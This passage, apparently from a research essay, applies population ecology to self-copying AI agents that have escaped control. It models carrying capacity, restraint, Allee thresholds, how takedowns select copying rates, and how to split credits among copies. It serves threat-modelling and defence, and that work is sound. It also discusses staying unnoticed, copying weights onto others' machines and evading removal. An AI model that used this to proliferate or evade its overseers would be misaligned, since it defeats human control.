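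In Boyce's model, a type that grows more slowly and needs more resources loses in constant conditions, but can win when the supply swings widely, because it shrinks less during shortages. Surviving a shortage is a separate advantage from growing quickly or needing few resources. Some marine zooplankton in seasonal waters store wax and use it slowly when food is scarce, whereas zooplankton in steadier waters seldom do. A copy that kept a large reserve of credits would gain a similar advantage if its income were irregular.

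Selection in a full environment doesn't always raise K, either. In Green's example, one type of animal withstands competition better than another and also does more harm to its competitors. Alone, the milder type settles at 200 individuals. The harmful type can still increase in number at that density, so it spreads, and its harm gradually lowers the number of animals that either type can tolerate. Once it has taken over, the population settles at 150. Green cites a population of roe deer in which dominant males kept numbers below what the food supply could support.

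In the fast and frugal pair, by contrast, every copy adds equally to crowding. If some copies used several times as much of a scarce resource as others but also tolerated shortage better, selection could favour the heavy users, and the environment would then support fewer copies.

### What K could mean for agents

Pianka calls carrying capacity "an extremely complicated and confounded quantity" because it combines renewable and non-renewable resources that vary across places and over time. For agents, it could depend on several things.

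Income is the simplest case to calculate. Suppose all the paid work open to agents brings in 780 credits a month, however many copies share it. If each copy needs 7.8 credits a month to keep running and replace losses, the work supports 100 copies. If each needs only 6, it supports 130. These are the K values of the fast and frugal lineages, and the frugal lineage's K is larger only because each copy needs less. As the number of copies rises, growth per copy would follow a curve rather than the straight line of the logistic equation.

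K could also depend on how much computing power agents can rent. A small population would hardly affect prices in a large market, so it might run short of paid work long before it ran short of machines. If it grew large enough to raise prices, it would be competing with other customers, so K would change whenever their demand changed or providers built more data centres.

For agents that copy their own weights onto other people's hardware, K could depend on the number of machines that are within reach and powerful enough to run the model. Zhou and Freeman's Android TV boxes would be an example. Each occupied machine leaves one fewer for the next copy, so crowding would mainly limit whether new copies can establish themselves, which can favour lifetime copies, R0, over growth rate.

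Whichever resource ran out first would set the limit, and frugality would help only with that resource. A lineage that halved its use of computing power would gain little if devices were the scarce resource. *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution*, a 2015 paper, describes a case that the geneticist Brian Charlesworth worked out, where the crowding that matters may come from only part of the population, such as the reproductive females. For agents, the relevant number might be the copies competing for one kind of work, not the total.

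### Frugality and restraint

A frugal copy can live on less than its rivals need, while a restrained copy takes less than it could and leaves the rest for others. The two may look alike from outside because both use little, but selection acts on them differently. Frugality benefits the copy that has it, so ordinary selection can favour it, as it does in the fast and frugal pair. The benefits of restraint go largely to other copies, including those that show none.

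Suppose ten copies draw on one pool of credits, such as a provider's free allowance. Each extra credit a copy takes this month reduces next month's pool by 2 credits, a loss all ten share equally. The copy that takes the credit gains 1 and loses 0.2. If all ten take an extra credit, each gains 1 and loses 2, so everyone is worse off. But whatever the others do, a copy that takes the extra credit ends up 1 credit ahead of one that doesn't. Selection within the pool therefore favours taking more, even though this shrinks the pool.

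The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this problem famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons. In his account, each herder on a shared pasture keeps all the profit from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder adds animals until the pasture is ruined. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and fisheries for generations. They generally had ways to keep outsiders out, watch one another's use and punish those who took too much. The tragedy is therefore avoidable, but these cases don't show that restraint can survive without such protections, because a large enough penalty for overuse makes holding back in each user's own interest.

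Biologists had a similar argument about predators. In the 1960s the ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin proposed that some predators might be prudent, taking prey in a way that kept the supply healthy. One objection is that a predator that spares a young, fertile animal may only be leaving it for a rival. Prudence would then evolve only if whole groups of greedy predators died out, and many biologists thought this selection between groups was too weak to outweigh selection within them. Slobodkin replied in 1974 that prudence didn't need selection between groups. He argued that prey evolve to be hardest to catch at the ages when they have the most reproduction ahead of them, so predators that take whatever they can catch will tend to take the old and the weak.

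On this account, the predator only looks restrained, and the same could be true of agents. A population of agents might leave most of a provider's free capacity unused because of the provider's usage limits, and might take more as soon as those limits were relaxed.

Real restraint can evolve if its benefits go mainly to others that share it. Under W. D. Hamilton's 1964 rule, it spreads when the benefit to others, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds the loss to the one that holds back. Relatedness here means how much more likely the others are than random members of the population to carry the same trait. In the ten-copy pool, a copy that forgoes the extra credit loses 0.8 credits overall and saves the other nine a total of 1.8 credits, so restraint spreads if relatedness is above 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.44.

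Spatial structure can raise relatedness, because offspring that stay near their parents tend to have kin as neighbours. A restrained group can then outlast a greedy one, as experimenters later found with viruses that infect bacteria. But staying close to kin also means competing with them. The mathematician Peter Taylor showed in 1992 that these two effects cancel exactly in a simple model, so staying close gives no advantage to helping neighbours. Restraint can spread only if groups that preserve their resources can send some of their extra offspring elsewhere.

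Self-copying agents could meet this requirement more easily than most animals, or hardly at all, depending on which lineages share a pool. Faithful copies of one parent share nearly every trait, so relatedness would be close to 1 in a pool used by a single lineage. But a free allowance or an online job market is open to copies from any lineage, wherever they run. If unrelated lineages shared it, relatedness would be close to zero, and restraint would mostly benefit rivals. Even in a pool that held only restrained kin, a single copy that changed its own instructions to take more could spread.

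Even staying unnoticed, which Turtel expects escaped AIs to do, can benefit other lineages at least as much as the one that does it. If heavy use by one lineage leads a provider to close an allowance that all of them rely on, staying unnoticed is a form of restraint, because it helps keep the allowance open for every lineage. A lineage that ignores the danger takes more until the allowance is closed.

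### When a small population cannot grow

In the logistic equation, a copy does best when few others share its environment. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) describe how the opposite could be true of agents that work together. In an October paper, they model a population that repeatedly tries to add members. They count only active systems that can help add others, so copied weights that nobody is running don't count. Unlike the lineages described so far, this population can also grow by recruiting agents that already exist.

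If the agents work alone, the population changes according to

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

where τ is how long an attempt takes, q is the chance that one agent's attempt succeeds, κ is the average number of agents that a success adds, and μ is the fraction of the population lost during that time. The population grows only if q is greater than μ/κ, the ratio of losses to gains. If each success adds half an agent on average and a tenth of the agents are lost in each period, agents need a success rate above 20%. The number of agents makes no difference, because doubling it doubles both gains and losses.

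If the agents collaborate, they make one joint attempt per period, and its chance of success, p, rises with the size of the population. When the attempt succeeds, the population gains κ agents for every existing member. Crawley and Tanaka treat each attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. Searching one level deeper resolves a constant fraction of the remaining failures, but the number of paths multiplies with each level. More agents can search deeper, with diminishing returns:

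p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a population of known size N₀, and β measures how much collaboration helps. In their worked case, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, β is 0.035 and the required success rate is 20%. Each doubling of the population then cuts the failure rate by only about 2.4%. Combining their case with the gains and losses above gives:

| Agents | Joint success rate | Expected change per period |
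|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −5.0% |
| 100 | 15.6% | −2.2% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +1.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +4.1% |

The population shrinks below about 463 agents and grows above that, although no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish alone. In a weak Allee effect, larger numbers help, but even a very small population can grow.

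Under these conditions, a lineage that stayed small to avoid notice would dwindle if its copies couldn't succeed often enough alone. Scattering would make this worse, since a thousand copies split into fifty equal groups that never shared their work would behave like fifty populations of twenty, all of them shrinking. Defenders would not have to find every copy, because once they pushed a collaborating population below its critical size, it would tend to decline without further effort from them.

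A quiet lineage could still persist if hiding reduced its losses enough. Halving μ from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the required success rate from 20% to 10%, which 16 agents achieve, so the critical size falls from 463 to 16. But if copying more slowly also halved the lineage's gains, the required rate would return to 20% and the critical size to 463. Slow copying helps in this model only if it reduces losses by a larger proportion than gains.

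The exact threshold is unreliable because small changes in β change it greatly. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to OpenAI's published results for teams of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws. β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other numbers unchanged, the critical size ranges from about 1,780 agents down to about 88. Each fit uses only three data points, and the test did not measure whether agents could add to their own population. Crawley and Tanaka present the fits only as a consistency check and do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold.

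They also assume that resources are unlimited, so κ stays constant as the population grows. Limited resources would cap the population, and if the cap were below the critical size, the population could never take off. The loss rate μ is constant too. In the example above, a population of 10,000 agents would shrink if its size attracted enough attention to raise losses to 15% per period. In another version of the model, agents interfere with one another when there are too many of them, and the population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

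The equation follows the average outcome, which can mislead when all the agents share one attempt. In the example, a success multiplies the population by 1.4 and a failure multiplies it by 0.9. At a success rate of 20% the average stays level, but a typical run of one success and four failures multiplies the population by 1.4 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.92. Keeping the population steady over many attempts would require a success rate of about 24%, and therefore roughly 1,900 agents instead of 463.

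The model leaves out selection because it keeps the mix of agents fixed as the population grows. In a population with inherited differences, a copy that used the others' discoveries without helping to search would have more resources left for copying. Free-riders could therefore exploit collaboration just as they can exploit restraint, and if they spread, the critical size would rise.

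## Theory: how removal changes the favoured pace of copying

Anyone trying to stop a population of self-copying agents would remove copies, and heavy removal seems to favour lineages that copy early. A copy that will probably lose its account next month gains little by saving resources for next year. Biologists have long made the same inference about animals, usually when studying ageing, but they still disagree about when it holds.

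George C. Williams (1957), in *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence*, asked why animals age, since those that stayed vigorous should leave more offspring. He proposed that some genes help early in life and do harm later. He imagined a mutation that hardens growing bones and, decades afterwards, the arteries. Accidents and predators kill many animals before the harm appears, so selection can favour the mutation. He therefore predicted that species with higher adult death rates age faster. Birds, which can fly away from danger, tend to live longer than mammals of the same size. Of 45 kinds of bird with reliable records, the flightless ostrich and emu were among the four with the shortest maximum lifespans.

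The theory assumes that an organism has a body it needs to reproduce but doesn't pass on. A running copy of an agent has a rough equivalent, because its accounts, its rented machine and its standing with customers stay behind when it copies its files. All three will decay if it spends its credits on copying instead of upkeep. Williams describes a flatworm that reproduces by budding off its tail end. The series of old head ends always died out after a limited number of buds, while most lines of successive tail ends carried on for long periods.

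Williams was writing about ageing, but people often draw a broader conclusion from the same reasoning. *Senescence* summarises the classical view that selection should favour early reproduction over maintenance late in life, because outside causes of death leave few individuals alive to benefit from the maintenance.

### Why an equal death rate cancels out

The early and waiting lineages show the problem with this reasoning. Each early copy makes 3 new copies after one month, while each waiting copy makes 8 after two months. Suppose takedowns remove half of all copies every month, whatever their age or behaviour. Half of the early copies survive to reproduce, but only a quarter of the waiting copies do. Lifetime copies, R0, fall from 3 to 1.5 in the early lineage and from 8 to 2 in the waiting one, so takedowns appear to hurt the waiting lineage more.

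But takedowns also slow population growth, which is what made waiting a disadvantage. Without takedowns, the early lineage triples every month, so arriving a month late cuts a copy's share of the population by two-thirds. With takedowns, the lineage grows by only half each month, and the same delay cuts the share by a third. The lower chance of surviving to reproduce and the smaller loss from delay cancel exactly. After a year, one founder has about 130 descendants in the early lineage and 64 in the waiting one, a ratio of about two, the same as without takedowns.

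The Euler–Lotka equation gives the general result. An extra removal rate d, equal for all copies, has two effects:

- It multiplies the chance of still running at age x, l(x), by e^(−dx).
- It lowers the growth rate from r to r − d, which multiplies the discount on later offspring, e^(−rx), by e^(dx).

The product l(x)e^(−rx) therefore stays the same at every age. Moorad, Promislow and Silvertown pointed out in *Evolutionary Ecology of Senescence and a Reassessment of Williams’ ‘Extrinsic Mortality’ Hypothesis* (2019) that this product determines how strongly selection acts on any trait at each age. If the extra deaths change neither the trait nor the fertility of the survivors, they can't change selection on the trait. For this reason, Moorad and colleagues called Williams's hypothesis wrong.

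De Vries, Galipaud and Kokko (2023), in *Extrinsic mortality and senescence*, illustrate the cancellation with an imaginary bat and mouse that differ only in their chance of surviving to each breeding season, which is 60% for the bat and 20% for the mouse. Each has 5 offspring whenever it breeds. A body durable enough to breed twice instead of once raises the yearly growth factor by 17% in both species, although it raises expected lifetime offspring by 60% for the bat and only 20% for the mouse. The growth gains are equal because the bat population grows three times as fast, so a late offspring contributes proportionally less to its growth.

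### Crowding brings the effect back

No population grows forever, and once its size is steady, a late offspring makes up the same share of it as an early one, so the discount on late offspring disappears. Whether removal then favours faster copying depends on how crowding keeps the population steady.

Peter Abrams worked this out in 1993, and *Density Dependence, Senescence, and Williams' Hypothesis*, a 2020 reply by Day and Abrams to Moorad and colleagues, restates the results. Williams's hypothesis holds when crowding lowers fertility equally at all ages, so that R0 determines fitness, and fails when crowding lowers survival equally at all ages, so that r determines fitness. In the second case, extra deaths reduce crowding, so the survivors live longer, until the overall chance of reaching any given age returns to its original value.

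Suppose a shortage of servers limits how many new copies the early and waiting lineages can establish, which has the same effect as lower fertility. The lineage with the higher R0 then wins. Without takedowns, the waiting lineage has an R0 of 8 and the early one 3. If takedowns remove half the copies each month, the waiting lineage still wins, but by only 2 to 1.5. If they remove 64% a month, the early lineage wins, with an R0 of 1.08 against 1.04. Williams's reasoning is sound here, but removal has to be heavy before it changes which lineage wins.

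Day and Abrams model an organism that can live for up to two breeding seasons and must divide a fixed capacity for survival between its first year and its second. Putting more into the first year amounts to faster ageing. For their graphs, they set fertility nine times as high in the second season as in the first. A population with unlimited room then evolves to put 60% into the first year, however dangerous the environment is. If crowding reduces fertility, the best share for the first year rises from 56% to 59% as the yearly chance of escaping outside causes of death falls from 90% to 60%. This change is small but in the direction Williams predicted.

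Moorad and colleagues argued that crowding cannot change selection by itself, and that added mortality matters only if something about it affects some ages more than others. They read Abrams's 1993 paper as agreeing with them, which Abrams denies. In the two-season model, though, the added deaths and the crowding both affect all ages equally, and the best division still changes. That seems to settle the mathematical point, although Moorad and his co-authors published a reply later in 2020, subtitled "Time to move on".

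Researchers still disagree partly about what counts as a higher death rate. De Vries and colleagues imagine a researcher who removes flies from a population and finds that the rest live longer because they have more room, which leaves the total death rate unchanged. If the flies then evolve no differences in ageing, she could conclude that removal doesn't affect ageing, or that her experiment never raised mortality. De Vries and colleagues see merit in both readings. For a self-copying agent, the first reading is more useful, since a defender chooses how many copies to take down but not how the rest fare.

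Moorad and colleagues also objected that real populations fluctuate. Day and Abrams replied that the Euler–Lotka equation applies only to steady growth, steady decline or a steady size, so neither side can use it to settle what happens in a fluctuating population. De Vries and colleagues simulated some of these populations. They set a type that ages and has many offspring against one that never ages but has fewer, under ten kinds of crowding. In some, conditions worsened gradually as numbers rose, and in others the population grew freely until it crashed or failed to breed. What mattered was whom the crowding harmed:

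| What crowding reduces | Effect of more removal |
|---|---|
| Survival at all ages equally | None |
| Births, or young finding a place | Favours fast breeding |
| Survival of adults only | Favours long life |

The last result is the opposite of Williams's prediction. More removal across all ages thins the population, so fewer adults die from causes that affect only adults, and a durable body becomes more valuable. Agents might face these conditions if only older copies had to compete for work.

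### Deaths that depend on age or condition

Removing copies at different rates by age can change selection even in a population with unlimited room. Suppose a provider screens new accounts, which removes half of all copies in their first month and none after that. The early lineage then multiplies by 1.5 a month, while the waiting lineage multiplies by 4 every two months, or 2 a month, and overtakes it. If the provider instead removes half of the copies in their second month, the waiting lineage still doubles every month, but the early one grows faster because it triples as before.

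Williams thought that deaths before maturity had no influence on ageing. That is true when selection maximises R0, since screening halves the lifetime copies of both lineages and does not change their ranking. But Moorad and colleagues show that in a growing population, deaths among the young strengthen selection for adult survival. They suggest that many patterns that seem to support Williams may have arisen because dangers affected the young and the old differently. The ocean quahog, a clam that can live for more than 500 years, has a hard shell and lives buried in the seabed, so safety could explain its long life. As few as 2% of adults die each year, but the young often fail to establish themselves, which would also favour long life.

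Deaths can also depend on an animal's condition. If predators mainly catch weak animals, more predators can favour slower ageing, because staying in good condition becomes a better defence. De Vries and colleagues cite salmon populations that age more slowly where bears kill many fish and pick out the ageing ones, and guppies that aged more slowly in populations with more predators. *Interaction Mortality* (Wensink, Wrycza and Baudisch, 2014) uses a more general model, in which death depends on how a threat interacts with an organism's condition. It finds that any rate of ageing can be best in any environment, depending on the organism's physiological limits. Knowing how many copies were taken down would therefore be little help in working out what takedowns select for, unless one also knew which copies they removed.

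### Random takedowns and takedowns triggered by activity

The visible copier makes b new copies a month, and its removal rate is 0.02 + 0.5b². A defender could raise either part of this rate. Indiscriminate takedowns raise the baseline of 0.02, which every copy faces, while takedowns triggered by activity raise the penalty of 0.5. The table shows what happens when one or the other is four times as high:

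| Monthly removal rate | Copying rate with the highest r | Copying rate with the highest R0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 + 0.5b² (original) | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.08 + 0.5b² (higher baseline) | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.02 + 2b² (higher penalty) | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The higher baseline subtracts 0.06 from every type's growth rate, so it doesn't change which copying rate gives the highest r. But it doubles the copying rate that gives the highest R0. In this example, R0 peaks where the added risk from copying equals the baseline risk. Slow copying gives a copy a long life only when the baseline is low, so when the baseline is high, a copy produces more copies over its lifetime by copying faster.

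Indiscriminate takedowns can therefore favour faster copying, but only up to a limit. As the baseline removal rate approaches 0.5 a month, the copying rate with the highest R0 approaches 1, the rate that already gave the highest r. Above 0.5, every lineage dies out. These removal rates are all constant, and sweeps at random times can have different effects.

The higher penalty slows copying by either measure. This helps a defender, who probably wouldn't know how crowding acts on a population of agents. In this example, the higher penalty also reduces growth much more than the higher baseline does. With unlimited room, the fastest-growing type has an r of 0.48 under the original rate, 0.42 with the higher baseline and about 0.11 with the higher penalty.

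Once selection has slowed the copiers, however, the number of takedowns could be misleading. If selection favours the highest r, then when the penalty rises, the winning type's removal rate before crowding falls from 0.52 to 0.145 per month. The defender would remove a smaller share of copies because the remaining ones would attract less attention. The example also assumes that each act of copying attracts a fixed amount of attention. If some copies could copy themselves less conspicuously, selection might favour those instead of slower ones.

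### Removal and the frugal copier

Equal removal can also decide the contest between the fast and frugal lineages. The fast lineage grows by 1 − N/100 a month, where N is the total number of copies, and the frugal one by 0.3(1 − N/130). If takedowns subtract the same amount from both growth rates, each lineage settles at a lower number when it is alone:

| Monthly removal rate | Fast lineage settles at | Frugal lineage settles at | Winner |
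|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 130 | Frugal |
| 0.05 | 95 | 108 | Frugal |
| 0.09 | 91 | 91 | Neither |
| 0.20 | 80 | 43 | Fast |
| 0.30 | 70 | 0 | Fast |

The frugal lineage wins when the removal rate is below 0.09, and the fast one wins above that. At a rate of 0.20, for example, a population of fast copiers settles at 80, and a rare frugal lineage would shrink by about 8.5% a month at that population size. Removal keeps the environment too empty for tolerance of crowding to matter.

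The same removal rate affects the two lineages differently here because crowding slows the fast lineage more. Each additional copy lowers the fast lineage's monthly growth by 0.01 and the frugal lineage's by only about 0.0023, so the fast lineage gains more when takedowns thin the population. If crowding lowered both growth rates by the same amount, the fast lineage would win at every removal rate it could survive.

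Takedowns at a removal rate of 0.20 would cut a population of frugal copiers from 130 to 43. If fast copiers were also present, they would take over and hold the population at 80. The total would still fall, but by much less than would be expected from a test on the frugal lineage alone.

### Harm to the host

Parasites face a version of the visible copier's problem, since a parasite that multiplies quickly may kill the host it is spreading from. Biologists call the harm a parasite does to its host virulence, and often measure it as the increase in the host's death rate. According to *Reconciling Pasteur and Darwin to control infectious diseases*, the pathologist Theobald Smith was among the first to set out how virulence might evolve. His work led to the view that parasites become harmless given enough time, because those that kill their hosts destroy their own means of spreading.

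In the early 1980s, Roy Anderson and Robert May, and separately Paul Ewald, challenged this view, arguing that the multiplication that harms a host also helps the parasite infect others. A very mild parasite may then spread too slowly to do well, and a very harmful one may kill its host before it spreads much. *Virulence and Pathogen Multiplication* explains that the argument assumes each further increase in harm brings a smaller gain in transmission. Virulence therefore settles at a low level above zero. Anderson and May drew on the myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99% of infected rabbits, but within a few years the most common strains killed fewer rabbits, and more slowly.

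The visible copier also has diminishing returns, because doubling its copying rate quadruples the added removal rate. Without diminishing returns, selection would favour copying as fast as possible. For example, if the removal rate were 0.02 + 0.5b, so that each additional copy a month added the same risk, both r and R0 would keep rising with b. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* makes the corresponding point about parasites. Transmission that levels off as harm increases leads to intermediate virulence, while transmission that rises ever faster leads to maximum virulence. The paper adds that few studies have tested which of these occurs.

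The evidence for the tradeoff is mixed. *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination*, which reports work on malaria, calls the hypothesis "poorly supported by data". *The Relationship of Within-Host Multiplication and Virulence in a Plant-Virus System* found no correlation between how much cucumber mosaic virus multiplied in thale cress and how much it harmed the plant. *Rapid evolution of virulence leading to host extinction under host-parasite coevolution* describes an experiment in which a parasite became more virulent with no apparent drop in the number of spores it produced. The paper's model predicted that virulence would keep rising if it did not reduce spore production. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015) reviewed the field in *The adaptive evolution of virulence* and found some notable successes in joining theory to data, but concluded that the two "do not 'speak' to each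 other very well".

The tradeoff supports Turtel's comparison between escaped AIs and parasites better than the idea that evolution protects hosts does. In this comparison, an agent's host is the account or machine it runs on. A copy with an account to itself loses its own future offspring if heavy use gets the account closed, so selection can favour lighter use even if other lineages gain nothing from it. That advantage may disappear if rival lineages share the machine. Biologists call a similar problem short-sighted evolution, in which a harmful mutant multiplies faster than its competitors inside one host even though it is less likely to reach the next.

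## Theory: how much to give each new copy

In the examples so far, all of a parent's new copies started with the same resources. But a parent with savings can also choose between giving more to each of a few copies and giving less to each of many. Twelve credits could start one copy with credits to spare, or ten that can barely run. Biologists call this the tradeoff between the size and number of offspring, one of the oldest questions in life-history theory.

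### Lack's clutches

The ornithologist David Lack argued in 1947 that selection favours the clutch size that leaves each pair of birds with the most surviving young. Parents can bring only so much food to a nest, so beyond a certain number of chicks, an extra one leaves less food for each and fewer survive in total. Many biologists in the 1940s believed instead that birds laid about as many eggs as the population needed to replace its dead.

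*Lack, Skutch, and Moreau* (Ricklefs, 2000) describes the dispute that followed. Alexander Skutch, who studied tropical birds, thought these birds laid small clutches because the adults lived long and needed few replacements. Lack answered that they raise "not only all the offspring that they need, but also all that they can". Skutch's explanation requires pairs to hold back for the good of the population, and a pair that raised one more chick could exploit that restraint.

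In 1944, Reginald Moreau had already suggested a different reason for small clutches, which was that large broods might wear out the parents and so reduce the number of young they raise over a lifetime. Godfray, Partridge and Harvey (1991), in *Clutch Size*, report that when experimenters added or removed chicks, they mostly found that the usual clutch was the most productive size or slightly smaller. An agent that gives all its savings to its copies takes a similar risk to Moreau's birds, because it stops running the first time its income falls short. The calculations below assume that the parent has already set aside a fixed sum for copying.

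### The Smith–Fretwell model

In 1974, Christopher Smith and Stephen Fretwell modeled how much a parent should invest in each offspring. Fox and Czesak (2000), in *Evolutionary Ecology of Progeny Size in Arthropods*, set out the model's two basic assumptions. The first is that a parent divides a fixed budget equally among its offspring, so larger offspring mean fewer of them. The second is that offspring that receive more do better. Smith and Fretwell also assumed diminishing returns, so each further unit of investment helps an offspring less than the one before.

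If the budget is E, each offspring receives s, and S(s) is its chance of surviving, then

expected survivors = (E/s) × S(s)

Suppose a parent has 12 credits for copying, and a copy that receives s credits becomes self-supporting with probability 1 − 1/s. A copy that receives 1 credit or less always fails.

| Credits per copy | Copies | Chance that each succeeds | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
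| 1.2 | 10 | 17% | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 33% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 50% | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 67% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 75% | 2.25 |
| 12 | 1 | 92% | 0.9 |

The best choice is six copies with 2 credits each, although half of them will fail.

*Notes on Life History Theory* (Munch 2018) shows how to find the best size on a graph of the chance of success, S(s), against the credits per copy, s. The slope of a straight line from the origin to any point on the curve is the number of survivors per credit, so the best size is where the steepest such line touches the curve. That line is tangent to the curve, so S(s) = s × S′(s), where S′(s) is the slope of the curve. Here the tangent touches at 2 credits and has a slope of 0.25, so 12 credits produce 3 survivors. Below 2 credits, giving each copy slightly more raises survival by more than 0.25 per credit. Above 2, the extra credits would produce more survivors if spent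 on another copy.

The best size depends on the minimum of 1 credit as well as on diminishing returns. Without a minimum, even the smallest sum would give a copy some chance and each further sum would help less, so a parent would do best to divide its budget as finely as possible. On this curve, the best size is always twice the minimum. In the monthly budget described earlier, a copy that earned nothing in its first month needed at least 6 credits, so the parent should give all 12 credits to a single copy, which would have a 50% chance.

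The parent's wealth doesn't affect the best amount to give each copy, because the tangent touches the curve at the same point. A parent with 24 credits should therefore make twelve copies at 2 credits each. Real mothers don't always follow this rule. *Maternal Size and Age Shape Offspring Size in a Live-Bearing Fish* notes evidence that offspring size varies with the mother's characteristics, although researchers dispute how much this matters.

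One possible reason is that parents need more than one resource. *Multiple resources and the optimal balance between size and number of offspring* (1988) extends the model to seeds that need both carbon and nitrogen, and finds that the best allocation then does depend on how much of each the parent has. An agent with 12 credits but only three accounts to run copies on would give each copy 4 credits, and a richer agent with three accounts would give each copy more.

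The tradeoff can also be hard to see in data. Fox and Czesak's table of arthropods lists 28 cases with a tradeoff between egg size and number and 11 without. Fox and Czesak suspect that differences in mothers' resources hide the tradeoff in many of the 11, since a large female can lay both more eggs and bigger ones. *The offspring-size/clutch-size trade-off in mammals* (2006) likewise reports the expected pattern only after correcting for body size. If agents with more resources made more copies and also gave each copy more, an observer might wrongly conclude that agents faced no tradeoff.

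### Fixed costs and large weight files

Some of the resources a parent puts into reproduction never reach its offspring. In *Seed size, pollination costs and angiosperm success*, Haig and Westoby (1991) point out that plants use resources to capture pollen and to make ovules that they abort if no pollen arrives. These accessory costs make up a larger share of reproductive investment when seeds are small, which may explain why seeds have a minimum size. In *Accessory costs of seed production and the evolution of angiosperms*, Lord and Westoby write that these costs often equal or exceed direct investment in offspring.

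Moving and loading a large weight file would be an accessory cost for an agent. If it costs h credits per copy, 12 credits pay for 12/(s + h) copies, and the best size becomes

s = 1 + √(1 + h)

On the graph, the tangent now starts h credits to the left of the origin, so it touches the curve further along.

| Fixed cost per copy (h) | Best credits per copy (s) | Copies from 12 credits | Expected survivors |
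|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |

At a fixed cost of 3 credits, making a third copy would leave each copy with only 1 credit, and all three would fail.

This suggests that weight copying favours making a few copies and giving each a lot, while text-file copying favours making many and giving each little. This is an inference from the model, and nobody has tested it on real lineages. The contrast would shrink if text-file agents had accessory costs too. An agent that opened five accounts and lost four to identity checks before any copy could use them would have paid for all five, much as a plant uses resources on ovules it later aborts. Identity checks would then lead to fewer new copies, but better-funded ones.

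### One rich child or a hundred poor ones

The commenter on eggsyntax's post preferred a hundred children with 5 million tokens each to a single child with 500 million, partly because a thief might empty only one wallet. If 5 million tokens is enough to get started, having a hundred children produces more successes on average even without theft. With the survival curve used here, 5 million is the best amount if a child needs at least 2.5 million to have any chance, and about 50 of the hundred succeed. If the minimum is 5 million, all hundred fail, and the parent should have fifty children with 10 million each. A single heir is the best choice only if the minimum is above about 167 million, a third of the parent's tokens.

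The commenter thinks 5 million tokens is enough because it far exceeds a model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. That would let a child start working, but it may not be enough for the child to find an income before its money runs out. The commenter also expects the first self-copying agents to waste most of their tokens, which would raise the minimum.

The argument about theft depends on whether the losses are independent. Suppose each wallet has a 20% chance of theft. The table gives the chance that the parent loses every child in three cases: the thefts are independent, a single flaw exposes all the wallets, or there is a 5% chance of a shared flaw and independent thefts make up the rest of the 20%.

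| Children | Unrelated thefts | Single shared flaw | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 20% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 20% | 5.4% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 20% | 5% |

When children face both independent risks and a shared flaw, three children give nearly as much protection as a hundred. Only reducing the shared flaw could bring the risk below 5%.

Thieves take 20% of the money on average however it is split, so splitting it protects only against losing everything. Biologists have made a similar argument for laying many small clutches when predators destroy whole clutches. Godfray and colleagues call this argument incorrect at first sight, because selection doesn't favor one strategy over another if both have the same average success within a generation. In a large lineage, one parent's good luck offsets another's bad luck. They allow that the variation can matter in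 finite populations, and it would certainly matter in a lineage with only one parent.

A shared flaw can also make a hundred children worse than one. Suppose each child has a 1% chance of meeting someone who discovers the flaw and can then empty every sibling's wallet. A single child has a 99% chance of keeping its money. With a hundred children, the chance that nobody discovers the flaw is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the family has about a 63% chance of losing everything.

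Variety among the offspring would help. Simons (2007), in *Selection for increased allocation to offspring number under environmental unpredictability*, simulated plants whose seeds risk a killing frost if they germinate early and lose growing time if they germinate late. Having more seeds improved a parent's long-run success because it spread germination more reliably over different dates. If all the seeds germinated on the same day, they would share the same fate however many there were. A hundred identical copies of an agent are in a similar position if they share a flaw.

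### Crowding and poor conditions

Crowding changes the best size only if it affects well-funded and poorly funded copies differently. If it halves every copy's chance of success, the curve is half as high everywhere, and the tangent still touches it at 2 credits. If it instead raises the minimum from 1 credit to 2, perhaps because new copies take longer to find work, the best size doubles to 4.

Competition among offspring, which the ecologist Warren Brockelman analysed in 1975, can favour larger offspring when success depends on being better provisioned than rivals. Suppose that each copy that gets through its start must then compete with one other for a place, and the better-funded copy always wins. If every parent gives each copy 2 credits, 3 of each parent's copies get through and an average of 1.5 win places. If one parent instead gives 2.1 credits, slightly fewer of its copies get through,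 but all of them win, so it ends up with almost 3. Selection then raises the amount per copy well past 2 credits, and each parent establishes fewer copies than it would if all had stayed at 2. Guppies also bear larger young in crowded streams with few predators.

Siblings can also help one another. Godfray and colleagues describe plant-eating insects whose larvae can't begin feeding alone. If new copies needed to collaborate, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model, a parent might have to start several at once even if that left each with less than 2 credits.

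Fox and Czesak find that large eggs generally have the greatest advantage in poor or stressful conditions, including starvation and competition among larvae. Most of the studies that found no advantage had raised the young in good conditions. *The adaptive significance of population differentiation in offspring size*, a study of least killifish, also notes that the benefit of larger offspring is sometimes very small or undetectable. A trial that gave new copies plenty of easy work could therefore underestimate how much starting money matters.

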